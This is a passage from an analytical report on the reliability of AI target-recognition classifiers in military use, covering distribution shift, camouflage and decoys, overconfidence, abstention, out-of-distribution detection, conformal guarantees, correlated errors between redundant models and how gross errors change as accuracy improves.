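Evidence from military use also suggests that accuracy falls when conditions change, but it is much less exact. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 report by the news site Defense One, describes an experimental US Air Force program for finding missiles on the ground. The program was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

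The 90% was therefore the program's own estimate, not a score from an earlier test. Simpson blamed the training data. Shaya's results make the change of angle a plausible cause, but the sensor and the number of missiles also changed, and Simpson gave only a rough figure without saying how many pictures it was based on.

In March 2026, Military Times reported that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These are the most widely quoted figures for Maven, but they come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, before American forces used Maven in Iran. They do not separate missed objects from false alarms, and false alarms matter more to civilians.

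The comparison with analysts also leaves out speed and coverage. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that the Maven team at first had no measure of human accuracy to compare with. She said the team thought the software's main advantage was that it could search far more territory than people, who could then check what it found. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second.

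In Manson's newer reporting, according to the review, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The objects also differed, Manson told The Wire China, so the background was not the only cause. In Ukraine, the software could not recognize objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

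The scores in Ukraine recovered after the Americans collected new satellite pictures, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the software. Manson points out that this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war. False alarms can also remain even when detection recovers. According to the review, long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometer it assessed.

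Small sensors on moving weapons add further problems. In an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that spray on the lens of a drone boat could make the software lose track of a ship. She also said, in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that automatic target recognition had "not been successful" on the autonomous drones the US was developing for a possible war with China. She attributed this partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to different drones, so the result doesn't reflect recognition accuracy alone.

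Camouflage also lowers the detection rate. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. His figure is a practitioner's estimate, given without a count of targets, and it covers only missed targets, not how often the software picks out a civilian vehicle by mistake.

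### Opponents change the data

A self-driving car also meets snow and unfamiliar streets, but other drivers seldom try to make it fail. In war, the enemy has a strong reason to make target recognition fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore list accuracy and resistance to jamming and deliberately altered inputs among the basic requirements for radar target recognition.

An enemy can make a rare input common, which undermines the usual reason for not worrying about it. Suppose a certain cover over a truck always fools a classifier, but only one truck in 10,000 has it. In an ordinary test of trucks, this weakness lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. If the enemy then puts the cover on every fifth truck, accuracy can fall by up to 20 points, even though the software hasn't changed. Crews can adopt the cover by noticing which trucks survive and copying them, without understanding why it works.

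The Good-Turing estimate does not apply here because it assumes that each kind of input has a fixed frequency, whereas this frequency depends on whether the classifier fails. A kind too rare to appear in a million training images can become common within weeks because the classifier was not trained on it and fails to recognize it.

Decoys do the opposite, drawing attention to something that is not a target. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a US exercise in late 2020 in which soldiers and marines used satellite pictures and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank. The inflatable tank was the intended target, so the algorithm was correct. But it might also label an enemy's inflatable decoy a tank. A person looking at the same picture might make the same mistake, so the error would not be gross, but it could still be catastrophic if people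 live next to the decoy.

Other deceptions affect only the machine. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, review experiments in which small changes to a picture of a school bus made a classifier label it an ostrich. In another case, researchers used a cheap projector to alter the light on a stop sign, and a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Amoroso and colleagues warn that an enemy could use such tricks to make autonomous weapons attack their own side or civilians. A trick on the battlefield would have to keep working as the distance and angle change, which is harder than fooling a classifier with one edited picture. If it did work, the enemy would have deliberately caused a gross error, one that a person looking at the same object would not make.

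Most camouflage is meant to cause missed detections, but it can also endanger civilians indirectly. If an army hides launchers under the canopies of delivery trucks, the other side's developers will want to add pictures of those trucks to the training data with the label "launcher". The retrained classifier may then find more launchers, but it may also mistake ordinary delivery trucks for launchers.

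## Why a classifier can be sure and wrong, and how far abstaining and cross-checks help

Wrong answers often come with high confidence scores, so a delivery truck mislabeled "launcher" can score above the software's threshold and be passed on. The Air Force program for finding missiles reported 90% confidence when it was right about a quarter of the time. This overconfidence comes partly from the way a classifier computes its confidence.

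### How scores become a confidence

A classifier first computes a raw score for each category, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

confidence in a category = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all categories

With the three categories from the earlier example, the calculation could look like this:

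| | Raw score | e to that power | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.91 |
| Truck | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0.06 |
| Bus | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 60.1 | 1.00 |

Because of the division, the confidences add up to one whatever the picture shows, and they depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a haystack gets raw scores of −6.0, −8.7 and −9.4, which means that no category fits it well. The differences are the same as in the table, so the classifier again reports "launcher" with a confidence of 0.91. That figure means only that "launcher" fits the haystack much better than "truck" or "bus" does. Developers can add an "other" category, but they then need training pictures of everything else that might turn up, so the long tail is a problem again.

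Classifiers are often overconfident even on pictures like those they were trained on. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. On 1,000 pictures held back from training, its average confidence was 98.1%, but it was right only 92.4% of the time. The network was poorly calibrated, since answers that a well-calibrated network gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

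Developers can often improve calibration by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.91 to 0.69 for both the launcher and the haystack.

Good calibration can also hide gross errors because it is averaged over many answers. If a classifier gives 10,000 answers at 99% confidence and 100 of them are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated at that level, but those 100 could include every bus with steel plates over its windows.

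### The threshold for attacking

Decision theory gives a simple rule for turning a probability into a choice. Let p be the probability that an object is a real target, L1 the loss from a wrongful attack and L2 the loss from a missed target. Attacking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L1, and holding fire has an expected loss of p × L2. Attacking has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × L1 is less than p × L2, which gives the rule:

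attack only if p > L1/(L1 + L2)

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. The launcher in the table would not meet it. Someone has to choose the ratio of 99, and the rule assumes that both losses can be measured on the same scale.

The rule requires the true probability, but the software has only a confidence score. Suppose the classifier gives plated buses a score of 0.995 for "launcher", but only one in 20 of the vehicles it can't distinguish from them is really a launcher. The score passes the threshold, so the software recommends an attack. If a missed target counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful attack as a loss of 99, the expected loss is 0.95 × 99, or about 94, from attacking and 0.05 from holding fire. The recommended option therefore has almost 1,900 times the expected loss of the alternative.

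Raising the threshold to 0.999 would prevent this mistake. It would also reject every real launcher with a score between 0.99 and 0.999, and a bus with an inflated score of 0.9999 would still pass.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such inflation has no limit in ReLU networks, a common type built from simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region the raw scores follow straight lines.

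Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a larger and larger factor eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between the raw scores grow in proportion to the factor, and softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence approaching 100%. With two categories, a gap of 2.7 gives 94% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The theorem covers almost every starting input. It requires only that no two categories have scores that change in exactly the same way within a region, and a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this condition. A temperature only makes the confidence rise more slowly, and a rule that rejects low-confidence answers doesn't reject inputs scaled this far.

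Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to pictures, because pixel brightness has a maximum and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Their experiments are therefore more relevant to target recognition. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10's test pictures, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on random noise. Neither house numbers nor noise belong to any of the ten categories, so a sensible confidence would have been close to 10% on both.

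The researchers then trained the network to give low confidence on noise, including noise they had altered to make the network as confident as possible. Average confidence fell to 10% on ordinary noise and 26% on house numbers, and the error rate on familiar pictures did not rise. But average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a companion collection of similar photographs of other things. The method worked best on pictures that look nothing like the training data. A plated bus looks a lot like other vehicles, so it is closer to the CIFAR-100 case, where the method made no difference.

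### Declining to answer

A classifier that can abstain passes doubtful inputs to a person or another system. Gogulapati traces this "reject option" to Chow, who worked out how the error rate falls as a system rejects more inputs.

If the software can refer a case, it should attack only when attacking has a lower expected loss than both referring and holding fire. Let c be the loss from referring a case, in time and effort. The software should then attack only if (1 − p) × L1 is less than c, and hold fire only if p × L2 is less than c. With L1 = 99, L2 = 1 and c = 0.1, it attacks if p is above 0.999, holds fire if p is below 0.1 and refers everything in between. When referral takes little time and effort, it therefore justifies a stricter attack threshold than the 0.99 that applied without it.

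Gogulapati tested how well this works on familiar pictures. The system ranked answers by how concentrated the confidences were on one category. It used 1,000 labeled pictures to set a cutoff, aiming to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The network answered 8,482 of 10,000 new pictures, and its error rate fell from 7.1% to 2.05%. The 1,518 rejected pictures included 534 of the 708 errors. The network had classified the other 984 correctly, so about two-thirds of the rejections were unnecessary.

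Confident errors were rarer but still occurred. Among the system's 5,000 most confident answers, eight were wrong, or about one in 600. This rate comes from a single training run, tested on pictures from the same collection as the training data. The 5% guarantee likewise holds only on average over similar pictures, so it does not apply to an individual picture or to changed conditions.

Another approach is to train a second program to detect the classifier's gross errors. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, built a checker that uses the classifier's list of confidences to predict whether it has, for example, called a cat a dog or a malignant tumor benign. If so, the checker switches to the most probable label in the other group. This reduced such errors by 7.7% for animals, 34.1% for skin lesions and 12.6% for prostate tissue. The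 animal classifier had confused cats and dogs in 1,843 of 18,500 pictures, so about 1,700 of those errors remained. One likely reason is that the checker doesn't use the picture itself, and a confident mistake can produce the same list of confidences as a confident correct answer.

Abstaining also requires something safe to do in the meantime. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the software kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. The car kept going even when the software answered "unknown object". A drone looking for launchers can usually hold fire, but an air-defense crew with seconds to identify an approaching object may have no safe way to wait, which makes c much higher.

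### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since unfamiliar inputs can get high confidence, developers also build detectors that try to flag them. Some use the highest raw score, which would separate the launcher (4.0) from the haystack (−6.0) even though softmax gives both 0.91. Others measure how far the network's internal description of a picture is from those of the training pictures.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested six such detectors on aerial photographs. They trained a network to recognize types of scene in one collection, then gave it the same types of scene from another. The network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The detectors' task was to identify which collection each picture came from.

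The detectors did poorly. Given one picture from each collection, the best detector rated the new picture as less familiar 77% of the time and the worst did so 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the detectors were set to identify 95% of the pictures from one collection correctly, they misidentified between 83% and 88% of the pictures from the other. The highest raw score worked hardly better than the ordinary confidence. These figures don't measure how many wrong answers the detectors would have caught, because the network still classified most of the new pictures correctly.

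Comparing whole batches of pictures with the training data worked better. One statistical test reliably detected the change from only 16 pictures, while others needed more. A batch test could alert a drone's operators that the software is working in unfamiliar surroundings, but the drone would have to collect the pictures first, and the test could not identify which vehicle in the batch is the plated bus.

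Combining signals does not necessarily help either. When Gogulapati added a simple distance measure to the confidence scores, errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers rose from eight to 34. That test contained only familiar pictures, so the measure might still help with unfamiliar ones.

There are also theoretical limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no algorithm can be guaranteed to approach the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input, however much familiar data it gets. For example, a certain blurred shape might sometimes be a truck, which is in the training data, and sometimes a new kind of launcher, which is not. The best answer depends on how common the new launchers are, and the training data contain no information about that.

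Detection can be impossible to learn in this sense even without overlap, because unfamiliar inputs might lie anywhere outside the familiar ones. But Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the unfamiliar pictures clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to the kind of pairwise score that Almansour and Tonguz used.

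Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think this theory is too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This makes detection a more reasonable goal. But a developer who has to promise a detection rate before a war needs to know that the available data are enough, and the weaker definition is less useful for establishing that.

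### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. It works with any classifier, however badly calibrated.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the standard method for predicting numbers. For labels, it could work as follows:

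1. Developers set aside 999 labeled pictures that the classifier has not trained on.
2. For each picture, they note how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label fell short of one.
3. They sort these shortfalls and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.95.
4. For a new picture, the software lists every label with a shortfall of at most 0.95, which means a confidence of at least 0.05.

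With the confidences in the table above, the software would list "launcher" and "truck" but leave out "bus", so an operator would see that the case is unclear. The guarantee holds because the new picture's shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000, so it is among the 950 smallest 95% of the time. This requires the new picture to come from the same population as the other 999, but the population changes when a drone moves to another city.

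Even without such a change, the 95% is an average over all inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. If plated buses make up one in 1,000 vehicles, leaving "bus" off the list for every one of them would lower the software's overall success rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

A guarantee for each individual input would solve this, but earlier work had shown that, without assumptions about the data, such a guarantee requires predictions too wide to be useful. Barber and colleagues therefore studied a weaker guarantee, 95% success within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. An obvious way to achieve this is to reduce the overall failure rate from 5% to 5% × δ, so that even if all the failures fell in one such group, it would still have 95% success. If δ is 10%, this means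 99.5% success overall. They proved that no method can do essentially better.

For a group that makes up one in 1,000 cases, such as the plated buses, the overall success rate would have to be 99.995%. The method above would then need at least 19,999 labeled pictures. With fewer, it would have to list every label every time. Even with enough pictures, the lists could be too long to be useful.

Guarantees for particular groups are easier to give if developers restrict which groups they cover. Barber and colleagues show how to do this for groups of similar inputs, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists other compromises, some of which add assumptions about the data. Developers who know about plated buses can collect pictures of them and check the success rate for that group, but they can't do this for a kind of vehicle nobody has thought of.

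### Two classifiers on the same picture

Engineers often protect against the failure of one part by adding another that does the same job. If two classifiers each err once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both err together once in a million. If the errors are correlated, the chance is higher:

chance that both err = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each classifier's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. With p at one in 1,000, the formula gives:

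| Correlation | Both err | If one errs, chance that the other does too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes joint errors about 100 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

Measured correlations are much higher than that. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of networks to recognize handwritten letters or the objects in CIFAR-10 and found correlations from 0.57 to 0.74. Giving the two networks different designs barely changed the correlation. Training them on different pictures lowered it from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters. Special training could bring it down to zero, but made the individual networks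 less accurate.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the pictures by how confident the two networks were. The correlation was 0.99 or higher among the most confident eighth and between 0.23 and 0.45 among the least confident eighth. The first figure may be imprecise because there were probably few errors among the most confident answers. But an attack threshold of 0.99 selects these answers, for which the second network offered almost no protection.

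More recent studies also find that models share errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten types of network that classify the ground in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. The networks differed clearly in accuracy, yet in one test all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes. A majority vote would have got all of those pixels wrong. Errors overlapped more among the four best networks than among all ten.

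*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports similar results for 17 models that answer questions about pictures. Their errors correlated at 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. By the study's estimate, the 17 models together were worth fewer than three independent voters.

Language models show the same pattern, although their tasks are further from target recognition. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had made them. If this also holds for target recognition, a second classifier will add less protection as both improve.

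In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote was sometimes wrong even when a model had the right answer.

None of these studies measured systems that err as rarely as once in 1,000 cases, so their correlations may not apply to the table. A joint error rate of one in a million requires a correlation of about 0.001 or lower. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is this low takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly, which here means millions of cases.

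Requiring two classifiers to agree also causes more missed targets. If each misses 10% of real targets independently, the pair misses 19%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the pair misses about 14%. Shared errors therefore reduce both the extra misses and the benefit of the cross-check.

### When a different sensor helps

Two networks that classify the same picture are both exposed to any flaws in it. They often share training data too, so both may learn the same shortcuts, such as relying on the viewing angle. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that people and vision models tend to make different mistakes, so a person is a more independent check.

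A different type of sensor can add information that the first picture lacks. A daylight camera does not record heat, so a classifier using its pictures would not be misled by heat into mistaking an SUV's hood for a carrier's exhaust, as the infrared detector was. Radar could also help in fog, which affects it much less than a camera.

Direct evidence is limited. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than changing the networks or their training data did, but the errors were still far from independent. Real cameras and radars differ from each other more than five views of a digit do, so their errors might be less correlated.

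They would do worse if one cause affected both sensors. A wall can hide most of a bus from both a camera and a radar. An enemy can put a heater and metal reflectors in an inflatable launcher so that it looks real to both. The two classifiers may also have learned from data from the same test range, with no examples of a bus with plated windows. A second sensor therefore helps most against errors that come from how an object happens to look to the first one, and much less when the developers never thought to include something.

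## Whether gross errors disappear as accuracy rises

Classifiers have become much more accurate since the early 2010s. Whether this will get rid of gross errors depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse: the error rate, the share of errors that are gross, and the number of gross errors per million inputs. They are related as follows:

gross errors per million inputs = error rate × gross share × 1,000,000

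Suppose a new version of a classifier cuts the error rate from 4% to 2%. The gross share could then move either way:

| | Old version | New version if the gross share falls | New version if the gross share rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Gross share of errors | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Gross errors per million inputs | 20,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Other errors per million inputs | 20,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |

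In the last column, four out of five remaining errors look absurd. Users might think the software had become worse, although it makes a fifth fewer gross errors than before. When the error rate halves, gross errors become rarer unless their share of all errors at least doubles, which here would mean that every remaining error was gross.

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs that Feldman and Zhang used. It has 1,000 categories, and researchers have tested hundreds of models on it. Because these are ordinary photographs, the results are only indirect evidence about infrared or radar images of vehicles.

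### Severity measured on a tree of categories

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, compared well-known networks from several years of progress on ImageNet. They measured the severity of mistakes with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. A mistake's severity is the height at which the branches of the right and wrong labels meet, so mistaking a dog for a lamppost is more severe than mistaking one breed of dog for another.

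The newer networks made far fewer mistakes, but the proportion that were severe had hardly changed. Bertinetto and colleagues concluded that mistakes were still "equally likely to be absurd or catastrophic when they do occur". If the proportion of severe mistakes stays the same while total mistakes halve, the number of severe mistakes also halves.

The tree is also only a rough guide to which mistakes are gross or dangerous. A tree of vehicles could put an army truck next to a delivery truck, but confusing the two could kill the delivery driver.

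Faulty labels also distorted the results. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that each ImageNet picture had only one label, though many pictures show several objects. Some labels were wrong. One picture of a school bus was labelled "passenger car", so a model that answered "school bus" lost a point. As models improve, correct answers marked wrong can make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes and hide a fall in the real ones. When Beyer and colleagues asked people to review apparent mistakes, the reviewers found fewer clear mistakes in the more accurate models. They counted a mistake as clear if the model was really wrong, whether or not the error was gross.

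Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) showed in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that the average severity of mistakes can mislead even when the labels are right. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 pictures. Forty are severe and score 10 points each, and 60 are mild and score 2, so the average is 5.2. A worse classifier makes the same 100 mistakes plus another 100 mild ones. Its average is 3.6, so its mistakes seem better.

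Karthik and colleagues found that several training methods designed to make mistakes milder had mostly left the severe mistakes in place and added mild ones. Averaging over all pictures, with a score of zero for each correct answer, avoids this problem. In the example, the original classifier then scores 0.052 and the worse one 0.072. By this measure, none of the earlier methods was significantly better than ordinary training.

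The average can also rise when a classifier improves. If the original classifier corrected 50 of its 60 mild mistakes and none of its severe ones, its average severity per mistake would rise from 5.2 to 8.4.

Karthik and colleagues suggested choosing the label with the lowest expected severity instead of the most probable one. They proved that when severities come from a tree, this rule never changes an answer with confidence above 50%, so it cannot correct a confident gross error. The attack threshold in the previous section does not have this limit because it weights a wrongful attack much more heavily than a missed target.

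Changing how networks are trained may help more. Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, trained networks to recognize broad and narrow categories together, and reported milder mistakes without a higher error rate. Developers of target-recognition software could try this with "military" and "civilian" as the broad categories, but the network could still classify an unfamiliar bus as military.

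### Mistakes that experts found obvious

Human review is a better way to judge how gross a mistake is than a tree of words. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one of the best models of the time made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. A panel of five examined them in detail. In one case, they confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by recognizing a bridge behind it and looking up what that city's taxis looked like.

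The panel decided that 298 of the apparent mistakes were correct answers, unclear cases or the result of bad labels. It rated about 154 (40.7%) of the remaining 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously incorrect. This is close to the definition of a gross error. For example, the model labeled some pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". The same model was slightly more accurate than the best human labeler on a sample of 1,000 pictures, so high accuracy did not prevent mistakes that most people would avoid.

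The researchers then reviewed a more accurate model, Greedy Soups. It made 249 real mistakes, of which 35.7%, or about 89, were major. The difference between this share and the earlier model's could easily be due to chance. But the number of major mistakes fell by about 42%, from roughly 7,700 to 4,500 per million pictures, while total mistakes fell by 34%. In this comparison, gross errors therefore declined about as fast as other errors, or faster, but they were still common.

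If each later model cut major mistakes by another 42%, going from 4,500 per million to one per million would take about 15 more models. The actual cuts may be larger or smaller, and the theory of the long tail is a reason to expect slow progress from adding data alone.

Most pairs of categories that the model confused came up only once or twice, so the researchers doubted that extra pictures of a few categories would fix many of the mistakes. In one major mistake, the model took a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel. The ten most similar training pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. A model could similarly mistake a bus for a launcher if the bus were in a place where the training data had only launchers.

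Vasudevan and colleagues built a small test, ImageNet-Major, from 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. Those four models necessarily score badly on it, so the scores of other models are more informative. Most older networks, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 of the pictures right. Over the same period, accuracy on ImageNet as a whole rose from 56% to 78%, according to Beyer and colleagues. So years of progress on typical pictures brought little improvement on these 68.

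More recent models did better, and the best of the four that the researchers tested got 42 right. Better models can therefore correct stubborn gross errors, though this one still failed on 26 pictures that the researchers thought a model could get right. They found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major mistakes before minor ones.

### Severe errors in 962 models

A comparison of two models can't establish a trend. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote software that sorts mistakes automatically and applied it to 962 models. For each apparent mistake, the software looks for an explanation, starting with the least serious:

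1. The answer is correct, but the original label was too narrow or named only one of several objects.
2. The answer is a category that an untrained person might confuse with the right one. The researchers defined 161 groups of such categories.
3. The picture shows something that is not in ImageNet's categories but looks like the answer.
4. The object is an untypical example of its category.
5. The answer often appears together with the right category, so the context may have misled the model.

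Any remaining mistake counts as a severe failure. Severe failures made up a smaller share of errors in more accurate models, so they declined faster than total errors. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as steeply once accuracy passed roughly 93%. Among equally accurate models, those trained on larger datasets also had a smaller share of severe failures.

This is the best evidence that gross errors decline as accuracy rises. It also suggests that Bertinetto and colleagues saw so little change because they studied older, less accurate networks and did not correct the labels.

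However, a severe failure in this study is a mistake that the software could not explain, whether or not people found it obvious. Peychev and colleagues also ran their software on the 378 mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues had reviewed. It left only 62 unexplained, while Vasudevan and colleagues' panel had rated about 154 as major. The software therefore explained at least 92 of the major mistakes, which kept them out of the severe group.

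A mistake can do harm even when its cause is understood. For example, a model answered "ski" for a picture of a person in a ski mask with mountains in the background, though there were no skis. For man-made objects, the share of errors due to misleading context rose with accuracy and reached as much as 15% in the best models. Such errors can still become rarer overall, but more slowly than other errors. If total errors fell from 8% to 3% of pictures while the context share rose from 10% to 15%, context errors would fall from 8,000 to 4,500 per million pictures. This matters for target recognition because civilian vehicles often share roads and parking lots with military ones, and the surroundings could mislead a model when, for example, a bus is parked among army trucks.

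Success on untypical examples was only weakly related to overall accuracy. This is worrying because these examples are the study's closest match to a bus with plated windows, but the evidence is limited. The panel put only 30 of its 378 mistakes in this group. Peychev and colleagues also chose the untypical pictures only from those that very strong models got wrong, and that selection alone could weaken the link with accuracy.

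### New mistakes after an update

Even if gross errors become rarer, an improved model can fail on inputs that its predecessor got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these cases negative flips. The error rate changes as follows:

new error rate = old error rate − share of inputs fixed + share of negative flips

An update that lowers the error rate from 4% to 2% may have fixed errors on 2% of inputs and introduced none, or fixed errors on 3% and introduced new ones on 1%, which is 10,000 new errors per million inputs.

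Negative flips occurred in every update that Yan and colleagues tried on ImageNet. When they replaced AlexNet with ResNet-152, a far more accurate network, about 3% of the pictures changed from right to wrong. They also compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If each network was right on half of those pictures, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5% of all pictures without improving accuracy. Yan and colleagues explain that training can produce many solutions that have about the same error rate but make errors on different pictures.

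Among the stronger models reviewed by Vasudevan and colleagues, Greedy Soups corrected 209 of the earlier model's mistakes but apparently made 170 on pictures the earlier model had got right. The panel later decided that 92 of all Greedy Soups' apparent mistakes were not mistakes, so at least 78 of the 170 were real.

Vasudevan and colleagues cite more reassuring work, in which the mistakes of more accurate models were mostly a subset of those of less accurate ones. This fits the earlier evidence that models share many errors. They also cite work in which training on larger and more varied datasets made mistakes more diverse. An update can therefore leave most old errors in place and still add some new ones.

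For people who use target-recognition software, a new mistake can be more dangerous than an old one. Suppose a crew has learned that the software often mistakes combine harvesters for launchers, so they check every launcher it reports in a field. After an update, the software recognizes harvesters but mislabels a type of bus it used to get right. The software may be more accurate overall, but the crew's habit still guards against the old mistake and not the new one.

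Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, especially on pictures the old one got right. With two networks of the same design, this cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of pictures, while the error rate stayed close to 30%. Averaging the answers of many networks cut negative flips to 1.7%, but required about 16 times as many parameters, which could be impractical on a small drone. These figures do not separate gross errors from other mistakes.

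### Whether improvements carry over to new conditions

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from familiar conditions. Better accuracy on familiar pictures would do little for a drone in an unfamiliar city if it did not also improve accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on data from changed conditions. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on both kinds of data. Models were usually less accurate in the new conditions. In many cases, when the researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other and stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, the results fell almost exactly on a straight line. Larger networks, longer training and more data of the same kind moved models along the line rather than off it.

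In one test, researchers trained models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and measured their accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018, in the region of the world where each model did worst. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that detect tumors in tissue samples were about 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, but their accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The radar networks that Liu and colleagues tested were another exception, since the network that scored highest on familiar scenes did poorly on new ones.

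Later research investigated when the pattern fails. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found that models that do better on familiar ("in-distribution", or ID) data sometimes do worse on changed ("out-of-distribution", or OOD) data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues produced the same reversal deliberately in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). They took satellite images, linked the labels to the region of the world so that the region became a shortcut, and scrambled labels with a probability of 50%. Then they trained more than 400 models.

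Among the models that had learned every training label, including the wrong ones, those that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on the new data. When the training labels were all correct, the two accuracies rose together despite the shortcut. They also rose together, though less closely, when the researchers stopped models from fitting all the wrong labels.

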